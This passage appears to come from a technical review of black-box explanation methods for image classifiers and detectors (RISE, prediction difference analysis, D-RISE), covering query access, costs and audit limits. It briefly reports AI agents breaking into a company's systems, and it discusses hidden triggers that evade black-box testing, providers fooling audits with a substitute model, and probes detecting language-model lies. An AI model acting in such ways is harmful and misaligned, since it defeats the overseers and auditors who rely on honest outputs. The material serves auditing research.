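Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, show how Gaussian samples can distort a map. The classifier VGG19 gave a photograph of a bird a 0.44 probability of being a "ptarmigan". Replacing part of the bird with Gaussian samples lowered the probability to 0.19, but replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16, so the background seemed slightly more important than the bird. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural look of the samples, which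 made the whole image out-of-distribution.

Their alternative, PatchSampler, is a neural network trained on ImageNet photographs to predict an 8 by 8 patch from the 24 by 24 patch around it. For each missing pixel and colour, it outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values, so the distribution can take shapes other than a Gaussian bell curve and its spread can vary with the surroundings. With PatchSampler, replacing background in the ptarmigan photograph hardly changed the classifier's probability, and the map concentrated on the bird.

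Yi and colleagues also replaced the weight of evidence with two other measures. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the tabular method's information difference (the change in the logarithm of the probability) under another name. Information gain averages the PMI over all classes, weighted by their probabilities for the full image. Suppose these probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 without the patch. The PMI values are 0.81, −1 and −1 bits, and the information gain is

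0.7 × 0.81 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.27 bits

Information gain is never negative. It also doesn't depend on a choice of class, which helps when no class is clearly the most probable. For one photograph, VGG19's top three classes were "zucchini" at 0.20, "slug" at 0.18 and "acorn" at 0.14, and the information gain map showed that the classifier was responding mainly to a herb at the bottom. Each query returns all the class probabilities, so this map requires no extra queries.

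Yi and colleagues computed deletion scores for 5,000 random ImageNet images. The PMI maps had a lower, and therefore better, average than the original prediction difference analysis and the other methods tested, whether the test turned the removed pixels grey or filled them in with a generative network. The team also made PMI maps with different replacement values, and PatchSampler gave better scores than the Gaussian, the patch's mean colour, noise or black. This second comparison is more useful because it shows that the better replacements helped independently of the new measure.

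Yi and colleagues also tested one explanation directly. VGG19 had labelled some images "Band Aid", and the maps highlighted the words "BAND-AID" printed in them. When the researchers erased the letters one by one, the probability of that label dropped sharply after the first few. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible map alone, because it tests the explanation with a separate change to the image.

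### Inpainting networks

Inpainting networks fill in missing parts of an image using all of the visible picture. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, placed one called DeepFill-v1 inside three attribution methods:

- A sliding patch, as in Zeiler and Fergus's method. This is the closest to prediction difference analysis, although it uses one replacement for each patch instead of an average over several.
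- LIME, which greys out random sets of superpixels.
- MP2, a white-box method that gradually enlarges a mask until blurring the masked area removes the evidence for the class.

They tested each method with its usual replacement and with inpainting, using 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a dataset of scenes. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 classifiers. Localisation error is the share of ImageNet photographs in which a box drawn from the map did not match the hand-drawn box around the object closely enough. Lower is better in every column.

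| Method and replacement | Localisation error | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Sliding patch, inpainted | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| LIME, grey | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME, inpainted | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| MP2, blurred | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.198 |
| MP2, inpainted | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.187 |
| Baseline | 39.7% | 0.208 | 0.215 |

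The baseline is a box around the whole image for localisation and a random map for deletion. Inpainting improved every score, but the localisation gains were small, and the sliding patch still located objects only about as well as the baseline. The deletion scores improved more clearly. On Places365, the sliding patch did worse than a random map with grey replacements, but better than a random map with inpainting.

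Agarwal and Nguyen traced part of the gain to patches outside the object. Greying out a 53-pixel-wide patch outside the object's bounding box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while inpainting changed it by 0.04. Grey patches can also make the classifier favour particular classes. It labelled about a fifth of LIME's greyed copies "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom), whatever the original photograph showed.

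Inpainting also made the maps more consistent. When the size of the sliding patch changed, the inpainted maps changed less than the grey ones on two of three similarity measures and tied with them on the third. However, LIME's maps of birds and medium-sized objects were more often stable with grey than with inpainting.

The inpainting network DeepFill-v1 works best when most of the picture is visible. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in a photograph and used the network to fill in everything else, it put feathers and beaks in the background. Prediction difference analysis mostly avoids this problem because it removes small patches. RISE hides about half of the image at a time, which is much harder for an inpainting network to fill.

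Yi and colleagues tried the same kind of inpainting network in their method, and its deletion scores were slightly worse than PatchSampler's. They attribute this to the network producing only one fill for each hole, whereas averaging over plausible contents requires several.

### Diffusion models and the generator's own errors

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. They can fill a hole with detailed content that fits the whole picture, and the random start lets them produce many different fillings. Blücher and colleagues compared diffusion with four simpler replacements: the average colour of the dataset, a patch from a random training image, a colour drawn from the same image, and an older algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the hole. When they tested three white-box attribution methods, the ranking depended on the replacement,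 so researchers still have to choose one even when realistic replacements are available.

Much of the recent work uses inpainting to test maps from other methods. *IBO* (2024) does this for tissue slides. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) does it for photographs with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. It fills the regions that a map ranks highest with content from the classifier's second most probable class, and checks whether the prediction changes accordingly. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) instead uses inpainting to produce explanations. It also reviews medical studies that replaced tumours and other lesions with realistic healthy tissue. The less closely related *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* uses a diffusion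 model to estimate the classifier's gradient from the classifier's outputs alone, without replacing patches.

A realistic replacement makes the map depend on a second model. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a drawback of Zintgraf and colleagues' approach, which avoids unrealistic inputs only if a model of the missing features is available. Errors in that model can be mistaken for properties of the classifier. Unnatural samples make unimportant areas seem important, as in the ptarmigan photograph. If the generator keeps restoring the original object, the map understates the importance of the areas it fills. If it inserts something new, the score can change for reasons unrelated to the loss of the patch. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* fills at most half of the image because Stable Diffusion often adds another object when the hole is larger. It also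 uses patches 16 pixels wide because the model fills isolated pixels poorly.

A generator can also share the classifier's biases if both were trained on similar photographs. Yi and colleagues found that a person gave VGG19 stronger evidence for "swing" than the swing itself did, because most training images for that class show someone on the swing. PatchSampler uses only a few pixels around each hole, so it can't reconstruct a rider from the ropes and seat. A better generator that uses the whole picture might put the rider back nearly every time. The person would then get a low value, so the more realistic replacement would hide the bias.

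Yi and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are explaining one black box with another. They reply that people can easily inspect PatchSampler's samples and see how they affect the attributions. Inspection catches samples that look wrong, but it is less likely to catch samples that look fine individually and vary too little, as when every sample puts the rider back. It therefore makes sense to look at several samples for the same patch, including patches with low attribution values, and, as with RISE, to recompute part of the map with a simpler replacement.

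### Removing whole regions

Square patches cut across objects, and what remains of an object often reveals the missing part. Seo and colleagues adapted prediction difference analysis to use superpixels, which follow the outlines in the image, so removing one can take away a complete object. They divide the image into 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 superpixels, remove each in turn, and average the maps from the five scales. This takes 62 queries plus one for the original image, compared with more than 460,000 for the sliding patch on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

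The method fills a removed region with colours drawn from a distribution based on the edges of the photograph, which usually show background. In a photograph of two dogs, removing the Samoyed lowered GoogLeNet's probability for "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%. Removing the other dog or the grass had little effect.

Their maps are sharp and easy to read, but much of the sharpness comes from the superpixels, which trace the object's outline before the classifier runs. Seo and colleagues tested how well the maps matched the shapes of objects in 100 ImageNet photographs, each showing a single object on a white background, and their method did best overall. The test suits the method unusually well, because filling a region with the colour of a white border removes the object almost perfectly. On a cluttered background, the same filling would leave a flat patch in the shape of the object. The method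 also sets negative differences to zero, so its maps can't show evidence against a class.

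## What access each method needs and what it costs

RISE needs a model that accepts edited images and returns a number for each one. Prediction difference analysis also needs a source of replacement values, and it uses far more queries than RISE on images. The query counts below are for a 224 by 224 pixel image with the published settings.

| Requirement | RISE | Prediction difference analysis |
|---|---|---|
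| Edited inputs | Images with large areas masked | Inputs with one feature or patch replaced |
| Score | Any number that rises with the model's support for the class | A probability for weight of evidence, or any such number for a plain difference |
| Repeatable outputs | Helpful | More important, because the differences are small |
| Queries | 4,000 to 8,000 | 462,250 |
| Data | None | Feature frequencies, example inputs or a generative model |
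| Weights, gradients or activations | None | None, except to explain hidden units |

### Edited inputs

Both methods need the model's outputs for inputs the user creates, so a record of past predictions isn't enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI audits, argues that an informative audit almost always requires the ability to query the system with inputs the auditor chooses. It discusses New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for historical data unless there is too little of it. An auditor with only those records could compare how often the tool selects men and women, but couldn't withhold an applicant's degree to see how the score changes.

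Developers don't always let outsiders query their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the most advanced systems is at the developer's discretion. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigators could not query the main model involved.

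A commercial service may also resize, compress or filter an image before the model runs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that people with only black-box access cannot study such components separately. A map made through the service therefore explains the output of the whole service, including its filters.

### A score for the class

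RISE works with any number that measures support for the class, even one on an unknown scale. Doubling every score, or adding 10 to each, would not change the pixels' true order of importance. Weight of evidence needs probabilities, because it uses odds. The formula will accept a "confidence" of 0.8 without an error, but the resulting bits have no clear meaning unless the model is right about 80% of the time at that confidence, so a plain difference in confidence is safer.

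Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, note that outsiders cannot read a model's logits and may not even know whether it has a softmax. If it does, and the service returns its probabilities, a user can still recover the difference between two logits, because the softmax's common divisor cancels:

ln p(sheep) − ln p(cow) = logit(sheep) − logit(cow)

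For the photograph of sheep, the model gives "sheep" a probability of 0.26 and "cow" 0.17, so the difference between their natural logs is 0.42. Using this difference as the score would show which pixels favour "sheep" over "cow".

The term "black-box access" does not always include output probabilities. Casper and colleagues class access to the probabilities from which a model samples its output as grey-box, an intermediate level, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also ranks access to log-probabilities above black-box access. An agreement to provide black-box access may therefore cover only labels or text.

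### Repeatable outputs

Suppose the model's score for the same image varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.05. In RISE, with 4,000 binary masks and p = 0.5, this adds an error of about 0.0016 to the difference between a cell's average scores when visible and when hidden. In prediction difference analysis, the average for a pixel well inside the image uses 1,000 queries, so its error is also about 0.0016. But the method compares every average with the score of the original image, which it queries only once. An error of 0.05 in that score shifts the whole map and can make evidence for the class look like evidence against it. Querying the original image 1,000 times reduces this error to about 0.0016 and adds about 0.2% to the total number of queries.

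If the provider updates the model partway through the queries, prediction difference analysis with a patch that moves from top to bottom will produce a map whose lower half explains a different model. Visiting the patches in random order, as RISE already does with its masks, turns this false pattern into noise. Resubmitting the original image every few hundred queries reveals the change.

### Data

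RISE needs no data besides the image. Prediction difference analysis also needs a source of replacement values. Someone without access to the classifier's training images may have to take these values from public photographs, or from a generative model trained on such photographs, and the photographs may not resemble the training images.

The Laplace correction also uses N, the number of training examples. If the provider does not disclose N, the user has to choose a value and should report it.

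### Explaining hidden units

Zintgraf and colleagues extend prediction difference analysis to the units inside a network. Let h be the list of values in one layer and z the value of a unit in a later layer. With hᵢ unknown, the expected value of z is

g(z | h \ hᵢ) = Σ p( hᵢ = a | h \ hᵢ ) · z( h with hᵢ = a )

The sum runs over the possible values a. Since z is usually not a probability, prediction difference analysis subtracts this average from the actual value of z to get the activation difference.

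For example, suppose z = 2h₁ − h₂, with negative results set to zero. If h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, then z = 5. If h₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 3 while h₂ stays at 1, z is 0 or 5 and averages 2.5. The activation difference for h₁ is therefore 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is positive because h₁ activates z. If h₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 while h₁ stays at 3, z averages 5.5. The difference for h₂ is 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, which is negative because h₂ suppresses z.

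A user has to read a hidden unit's activation to measure how patches of the image affect it. To withhold a hidden unit, the user must also overwrite its value partway through a run and know what values it normally takes. Ordinary commercial interfaces don't let users read or overwrite activations. A user with the necessary access can explain more units without more runs, because each run computes the activations of all of them.

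Zintgraf and colleagues applied the method to three layers of GoogLeNet, using a photograph of a tabby cat. They averaged the results over each feature map, a group of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image. The first layer responded to simple features such as edges, and a middle layer to larger ones such as parts of the cat's face. Few feature maps were active in the last convolutional layer, which they took as a sign of specialisation. Across several photographs, one map in the middle layer responded mostly to animals' eyes and another to the background. These descriptions come from looking at a handful of maps. Editing the eyes out of a photograph would have tested whether the map that responded to eyes depends on them.

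### When the interface returns less

Some interfaces return only the most probable classes. If the chosen class is missing from the list, its probability is at most the lowest listed probability or 1 minus the sum of the listed probabilities, whichever is smaller. For example, if five listed classes total 0.95 and the lowest has 0.03, the missing class has between 0 and 0.03. A RISE user can make two maps from the same queries, one with the missing scores set to zero and one with them set to their upper limits. At every pixel, the map from complete scores would lie between these two. The gap should be small for a class that the model strongly favours, but a class that never appears on the list has no usable map. Prediction difference analysis works well when the chosen class is the top one, because removing a small patch rarely pushes it off the list.

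If the interface returns only a label, RISE can use a score of 1 when the label is the chosen class and 0 otherwise. A pixel's importance is then the share of copies that keep the label when the pixel is visible. In the three-cell image from earlier, suppose the service gives the label only when the score is above 0.5, so that cells 1 and 2 must both be visible:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Mean over all masks |
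|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance from scores | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Importance from labels | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The useless third cell is still at the mean, but the map no longer shows that cell 1 matters more than cell 2. Showing cell 1 alone raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4, which is not enough to change the label. The keep-probability p also matters more when the model returns only labels. If 99% of the copies keep the label, 4,000 queries contain only about 40 changes, so it makes sense to lower p until the label persists about half the time.

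Prediction difference analysis usually fails when the model returns only a label. If removing a patch lowers the top class from 0.92 to 0.80, the label stays the same and the patch scores zero, so most or all of the map will be blank. Removing larger regions can help. Removing the whole Samoyed, as Seo and colleagues did, would have changed the label.

RISE works better with a label the model samples at random than with one that is always the same for a given input. If a model answers "sheep" in 40% of its replies to the same masked image, scoring each reply 1 for "sheep" and 0 otherwise gives an average of 0.4. RISE already averages over thousands of masked copies, so one reply per copy gives the same map as the probabilities would, but with more noise. In the three-cell example, the variance of a single score rises from 0.107 to 0.234, so the map needs a little over twice as many masks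 to be equally precise.

Rounding to two decimal places does little harm to most RISE maps, because the scores vary by much more than 0.01 and the errors largely cancel out. But if a class's probability never reaches 0.005, every score rounds to zero. Rounding distorts weight of evidence most when probabilities are near certainty. A change from 0.994 to 0.996 is equivalent to 0.59 bits, but the values round to 0.99 and 1.00, and a probability of 1.00 has infinite odds. The Laplace correction makes the result finite but doesn't recover the lost digits.

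Rate limits can make an affordable analysis impractically slow. At 60 queries a minute, 4,000 masks take 67 minutes, and 462,250 queries take more than five days. A RISE run that stops early still gives a noisy map of the whole image. Prediction difference analysis can also give a rough early map if the user tests widely spaced patches first and fills in the gaps later.

Input filters can create false patterns, because the copies they reject may differ systematically from those they accept. Suppose a filter rejects any copy of the three-cell image in which cells 1 and 3 are both hidden. Among the six accepted masks, the mean score is 0.375 with cell 3 visible and 0.650 with it hidden. The model ignores cell 3, but the cell looks like strong evidence against the class because cell 1 is visible in every accepted copy that hides cell 3. Fitting one linear regression to all three cells gives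 cell 3 a coefficient of exactly zero in this example. Regression may not fully correct for more complicated filters, so a report should state how many copies the filter rejected.

### What commercial interfaces return in late 2026

OpenAI's API reference lists token log-probabilities as an optional output for language models. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that a model produces one at a time, and a user can request log-probabilities for up to 20 alternatives at each position. A user could send a masked image, ask whether it shows a sheep, and use the probability of "yes" as the score.

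The log-probability option does not work with every model or setting. Reasoning models, which produce intermediate text before they answer, do not support it, according to an error message a user quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. They disappeared when the user also required the reply to follow a fixed format, which is how many people would set up a classification task.

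These are users' reports about older models. By November 2026, OpenAI's documentation recommended GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The API reference describes the option for the interface as a whole, so a test request is needed to confirm that it works with the exact model and settings planned.

Outputs from reasoning models can also be harder to repeat. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, forum users report that these models generally don't accept sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. A user who can't set the temperature to zero can still run RISE on sampled answers, as described above. But switching reasoning off to get probabilities changes how the model reaches its answer, so the resulting map may not apply to the model with reasoning on.

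Image-recognition services need a separate check. Google, Microsoft and IBM were already selling them in 2019, when Gu and Tresp tested a variant of prediction difference analysis on commercial systems. Some services score each label independently, so the scores may not add up to 1. Sending a few ordinary photographs several times each will show whether the service returns scores, how many labels it lists, how much it rounds the scores and whether it gives the same answers each time. Sending masked copies will show whether it accepts them.

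### Counting the queries

RISE uses one query per mask, so the number of pixels does not enter the count directly.

For prediction difference analysis, a patch k pixels wide fits into an image n pixels wide at n − k + 1 positions along each side. With S replacements at each position, the number of queries is

S · (n − k + 1)² = 10 × 215² = 462,250

The original image takes one more query. A table row takes far fewer queries, one for the row itself and one for each value of each feature. A row with twenty features that have ten values each takes 201.

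Moving the patch by more than one pixel at a time cuts the count sharply. With a stride of s pixels, there are (n − k)/s + 1 positions along each side, rounded down:

| Stride | Positions | Queries with S = 10 | Queries behind a typical pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46,225 | 462,250 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 11,664 | 116,640 | 250 |
| 5 | 1,849 | 18,490 | 40 |
| 10 | 484 | 4,840 | 10 |

At a stride of 10, the patches no longer overlap and the count is close to RISE's. Strides of 5 and 10 leave a four-pixel strip uncovered along two edges, unless the user adds a final row and column of patches.

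As the last column shows, fewer queries per pixel make the map noisier, and a large stride makes it blocky. Gu and Tresp saw little difference between strides of 1 and 5 and chose 5 for their experiments. Their variant classifies each patch alone instead of removing it, so their result is only indirect evidence for the original method.

Reducing S also lowers the number of queries. With a stride of 1 and S = 1, the analysis takes 46,225 queries, and a typical pixel's score is still based on 100 of them. This works well for the probability difference, but it changes the quantity computed for weight of evidence, because with only one sample there is no averaging before the logarithm.

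### Running times in 2017 and 2019

Zintgraf and colleagues reported average times of 20, 30 and 70 minutes per image for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG on a graphics processor (GPU). Gu and Tresp timed the method again in 2019 on a Tesla K80 and compared it with LIME. The times below are in minutes.

| Classifier | Prediction difference analysis, 2017 | Prediction difference analysis, 2019 | LIME, 2019 |
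|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 20 | 20.71 | 4.03 |
| GoogLeNet | 30 | – | – |
| VGG16 | 70 | 86.62 | 5.17 |
| Inception-v3 | – | 184.67 | 6.06 |
| ResNet | – | 97.21 | 4.46 |
| DenseNet | – | 61.25 | 3.36 |

Without a GPU, the analysis took 380.82 minutes on AlexNet, more than six hours. These times are dated, but they show that running time depends heavily on the classifier and the hardware, even for the same method.

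Neither comparison included RISE. If VGG16 ran 462,250 queries in 86.62 minutes, it processed about 89 a second, and at that speed 4,000 RISE masks would take about 45 seconds. Petsiuk and colleagues still call RISE computationally heavy. They compare it with methods including Grad-CAM, a white-box method that needs only one run of the network and one gradient calculation.

Zintgraf and colleagues argue that long waits are acceptable for many medical tests if the patient is not in immediate danger. Their method took about half an hour to analyze each brain scan on an ordinary processor. Their argument is reasonable for explaining one patient's scan, but less so for testing a method on thousands of images.

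### The cost at a stated price

The price per query depends on the service, the size of the image and the length of the reply. The table assumes an example price of $0.001, which is not any provider's rate, and the costs scale in proportion to this price. The last column applies a 40% discount, the same as OpenAI offers on its standard token rates for work that can wait up to eight hours.

| Analysis of one image | Queries | Cost at $0.001 | With 40% off |
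|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 | $4.00 | $2.40 |
| RISE, 8,000 masks | 8,000 | $8.00 | $4.80 |
| Prediction difference analysis, stride 1 | 462,250 | $462.25 | $277.35 |
| Prediction difference analysis, stride 5 | 18,490 | $18.49 | $11.09 |
| Seo and colleagues' superpixels | 63 | $0.06 | $0.04 |

Both methods work well with slow processing because no query depends on another's result. Slow processing is less convenient for a user who keeps adding masks until two maps agree, since each round could take eight hours.

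Running a model on one's own or rented hardware is far cheaper. Suppose a rented GPU costs $2 an hour and classifies 1,000 images a second. RISE with 8,000 masks would take 8 seconds and cost less than half a cent. The full prediction difference analysis would take under 8 minutes and cost about 26 cents, not counting the time to generate replacements. The price difference matters most for research. Sakowicz's test of RISE on 50,000 images took 400 million queries per run with ResNet50, which would cost about $222 on this GPU and $400,000 through the service.

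### What queries cannot establish

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits can show that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but can't rule out others. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors choose the ones they consider relevant and may overlook the same problems as the developer. An importance map has an even narrower scope because it examines only one input. If a classifier changes its answer when a yellow sticker appears, thousands of masked copies of a photograph without the sticker won't reveal it.

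*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) makes the point exact for a finite list of inputs. To certify that a behaviour never occurs on N inputs, with no other information about the model, an auditor has to test all N. If w of the inputs cause the behaviour and the auditor tests a random B of them, the chance of missing every one is

C(N − w, B) / C(N, B)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a million inputs, ten of them harmful, 8,000 random tests miss all ten about 92% of the time.

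*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), a preprint, reaches a related conclusion for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden context. Black-box testing cannot establish whether such a model is safe if the number of queries times the context's frequency is around one or less. For example, if a trigger appears in one test input in 10,000, 4,000 queries have only a 33% chance of including it. In the paper's framework, probing the model's internals avoids this limit. Probing can only help if the context leaves a detectable trace in those internals.

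Queries also give limited information about concepts that no single feature represents. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) contrasts a job applicant's education level, which has a clear set of values to test, with gender, which a model can infer from several other features. Prediction difference analysis might assign the gender column a value of zero even if the model discriminates through those other features. Withholding them together would help only if the auditor knew which ones they were.

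Casper and colleagues also warn about deception, citing research in which adversaries exploited black-box explanation methods to make harmful decisions look acceptable. RISE is easy to deceive in this way because its masked copies look nothing like ordinary photographs. A dishonest provider could detect them and use a harmless model to answer them, and the map would then describe that model. Realistic replacements make detection harder, although hundreds of thousands of nearly identical images would still stand out.

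Casper and colleagues say that white-box access allows more accurate explanations, but they acknowledge that current tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. On the image benchmarks in the RISE paper, RISE got better deletion and insertion scores than Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM uses the model's internals.

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested the effect of access by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large the probe was.

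The first audit estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while extra access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers' explanation is that the outputs already contain the information the audit needs. The same reasoning should apply to attributions, which also describe how outputs depend on inputs, but the experiment didn't test them.

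The second audit tested whether the probe could detect a dishonest developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With labels alone, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Access to the logit helped, as did access to the hidden layers closest to the output and to the input. RISE and prediction difference analysis both assume that each score belongs to the copy of the input the user submitted, and on this evidence labels alone cannot confirm that. The classifiers in the test had only five input features, so the result may not carry over in detail to large image models.

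The third audit tested how well the probes detected lies in the replies of four large language models. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers averaged 0.90, while those with access to one hidden layer averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts. But when probes with full access and the most data were tested on kinds of lies absent from their training, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies, more access made the results worse.

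## Applying RISE to object detectors, captions and other outputs

Petsiuk and colleagues define the model as any function that takes an image and returns a single confidence score, so RISE can explain any output that a user can reduce to one number per query. The masks and the weighted average stay the same. The main decision is which number to use, because it determines what the map explains.

### Captions

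A captioning model describes an image one word at a time. At each step, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability based on the image and the words so far. To explain one word, Petsiuk and colleagues use its probability as the score:

f(I, s, w) = P( w | I, s )

Here I is the image, w is the word and s is the part of the sentence before w. The user keeps s fixed and replaces I with masked copies. If the model wrote a new caption for each copy instead, w might follow different words or not appear at all, so the scores would not be comparable.

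The RISE paper shows maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street". The caption doesn't have to come from the model, and the paper also shows a map for "white" as the first word of a caption. All these maps are for one photograph, and the paper does not measure how well RISE works on captions.

The earlier words in a caption can hide the effect of the image on the next word. After "A horse and", a model may give "carriage" a high probability whatever the photograph shows. If the probability is 0.60 with the carriage visible and 0.50 with it hidden, the carriage seems to matter little. If the user instead scores "carriage" straight after "A", the probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.02, and the effect of the carriage would be clear.

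Scoring the probability of "yes" in answer to a question about an image, as described earlier, works in the same way.

### How D-RISE explains a detected object

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that plain RISE can be adapted to detectors, but that it mainly explains a box's class and cannot explain its location. Masking an image can also shift a box, change its class or split it into several boxes, so no single output can be followed from one masked copy of the image to the next.

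Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solve this with D-RISE, which scores each masked copy by how closely the detector's output matches the original detection. Most detectors first produce a long list of candidate boxes, called proposals. Each proposal has four coordinates and a probability for every class. Some detectors, such as YOLOv3, also give it an objectness score, the probability that the box contains an object of any class. D-RISE uses these proposals as follows:

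1. Choose the detection to explain, called the target. It consists of a box and a class.
2. Make random masks in the same way as RISE and run the detector on every masked copy.
3. Compare each proposal with the target by the overlap of their boxes, the similarity of their class probabilities and the proposal's objectness.
4. Multiply the three numbers. The highest product among a copy's proposals becomes the weight of its mask.
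5. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its weight.

The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The class similarity is the cosine similarity between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 when the lists are in the same proportions and 0 when no class has a nonzero probability in both. For a target with probability 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else, it equals the proposal's probability for "dog" divided by the square root of the sum of the proposal's squared class probabilities.

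For example, suppose the target is a dog in a box 100 pixels square. On one masked copy, the detector makes three proposals. Proposal A has a box of the same size, shifted 20 pixels to the right. It shares 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels with the target box, and together the two boxes cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. A's class similarity to the target is 0.6/√(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.88. Proposal B has the same box as the target, but the detector scores it higher as a cat than as a dog. Proposal C is another dog elsewhere in the picture.

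| Proposal | Overlap | Probabilities for dog, cat, person | Class similarity | Objectness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| C | 0 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |

The mask's weight is 0.53. Multiplying the numbers means a proposal must match in every respect to score well. Adding them would have given proposal C a score of 1.99, although it is for the wrong dog.

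Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the probabilities. If proposal A's were 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, its class similarity would still be 0.88. Objectness can make up for this, but Faster R-CNN, the other detector in the paper, does not provide it, so D-RISE leaves that factor out. Including the probability of "background" in the comparison would help with such a detector. If background had the remaining 0.90, the class similarity would fall to 0.07.

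Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks, usually made from a 16 by 16 grid, and kept each grid cell with probability 0.5. This took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on a Tesla V100 GPU, and they used the same model runs to explain every detection in the image. Their maps from a 30 by 30 grid had speckles, which they attribute to using too few masks for so fine a grid. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, nonetheless credits RISE's soft masks with producing noise-free maps.

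XAITK-Saliency's *Tutorial* on D-RISE uses only 200 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. That is enough to show that the software works, but the sampling error is five times what 5,000 masks would give on the same grid. The tutorial also warns that D-RISE values tend to span a small range, so users should check the colour scale.

### What D-RISE found

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with two white-box methods on all of YOLOv3's detections in the validation images of MS-COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The middle columns show how often the map's highest point fell inside the object's box and inside its exact outline.

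| Method | In the box | In the outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |
| Gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |

D-RISE did best on every measure, although its lead on deletion was very small. The comparison favours D-RISE because the deletion and insertion tests used its own measure of similarity, while the white-box methods explained only a class probability. In YOLOv3, Grad-CAM also tended to highlight every object of a similar class instead of just the one being explained.

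A test with a planted flaw gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained YOLOv3 on images with a coloured dot at one corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign. On ordinary test images, the detector's average precision fell by about 11% of its usual level for hydrants and 13% for stop signs. When they moved the dot onto background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot at the corner where the dot had been in training.

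Individual maps can be harder to interpret. In one image with the dot, the detector mistook a hydrant for a bottle. According to the paper's text, the cause was the hydrant's top, which resembles a bottle top, but according to the caption under the same map, it was the dot. Removing each in turn would have helped to show which caused the error.

D-RISE can also explain an object that the detector missed, because the user can specify the target by hand. In one photograph, YOLOv3 missed a backpack, but the map for the missing box highlighted the backpack's straps. This suggests that the detector responded to the straps and lost the backpack at a later stage. To explain a box in the wrong place, the researchers took the difference between the maps for the predicted box and the correct box. In one case, the difference showed that an umbrella's handle had stretched the predicted box.

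Averaging the maps for a whole class can reveal patterns in what the detector uses that a single map cannot. The average map for "sink" had high values above the bounding box, where the tap usually is. The MS-COCO labels exclude the tap from the sink, but the detector had learned to use it.

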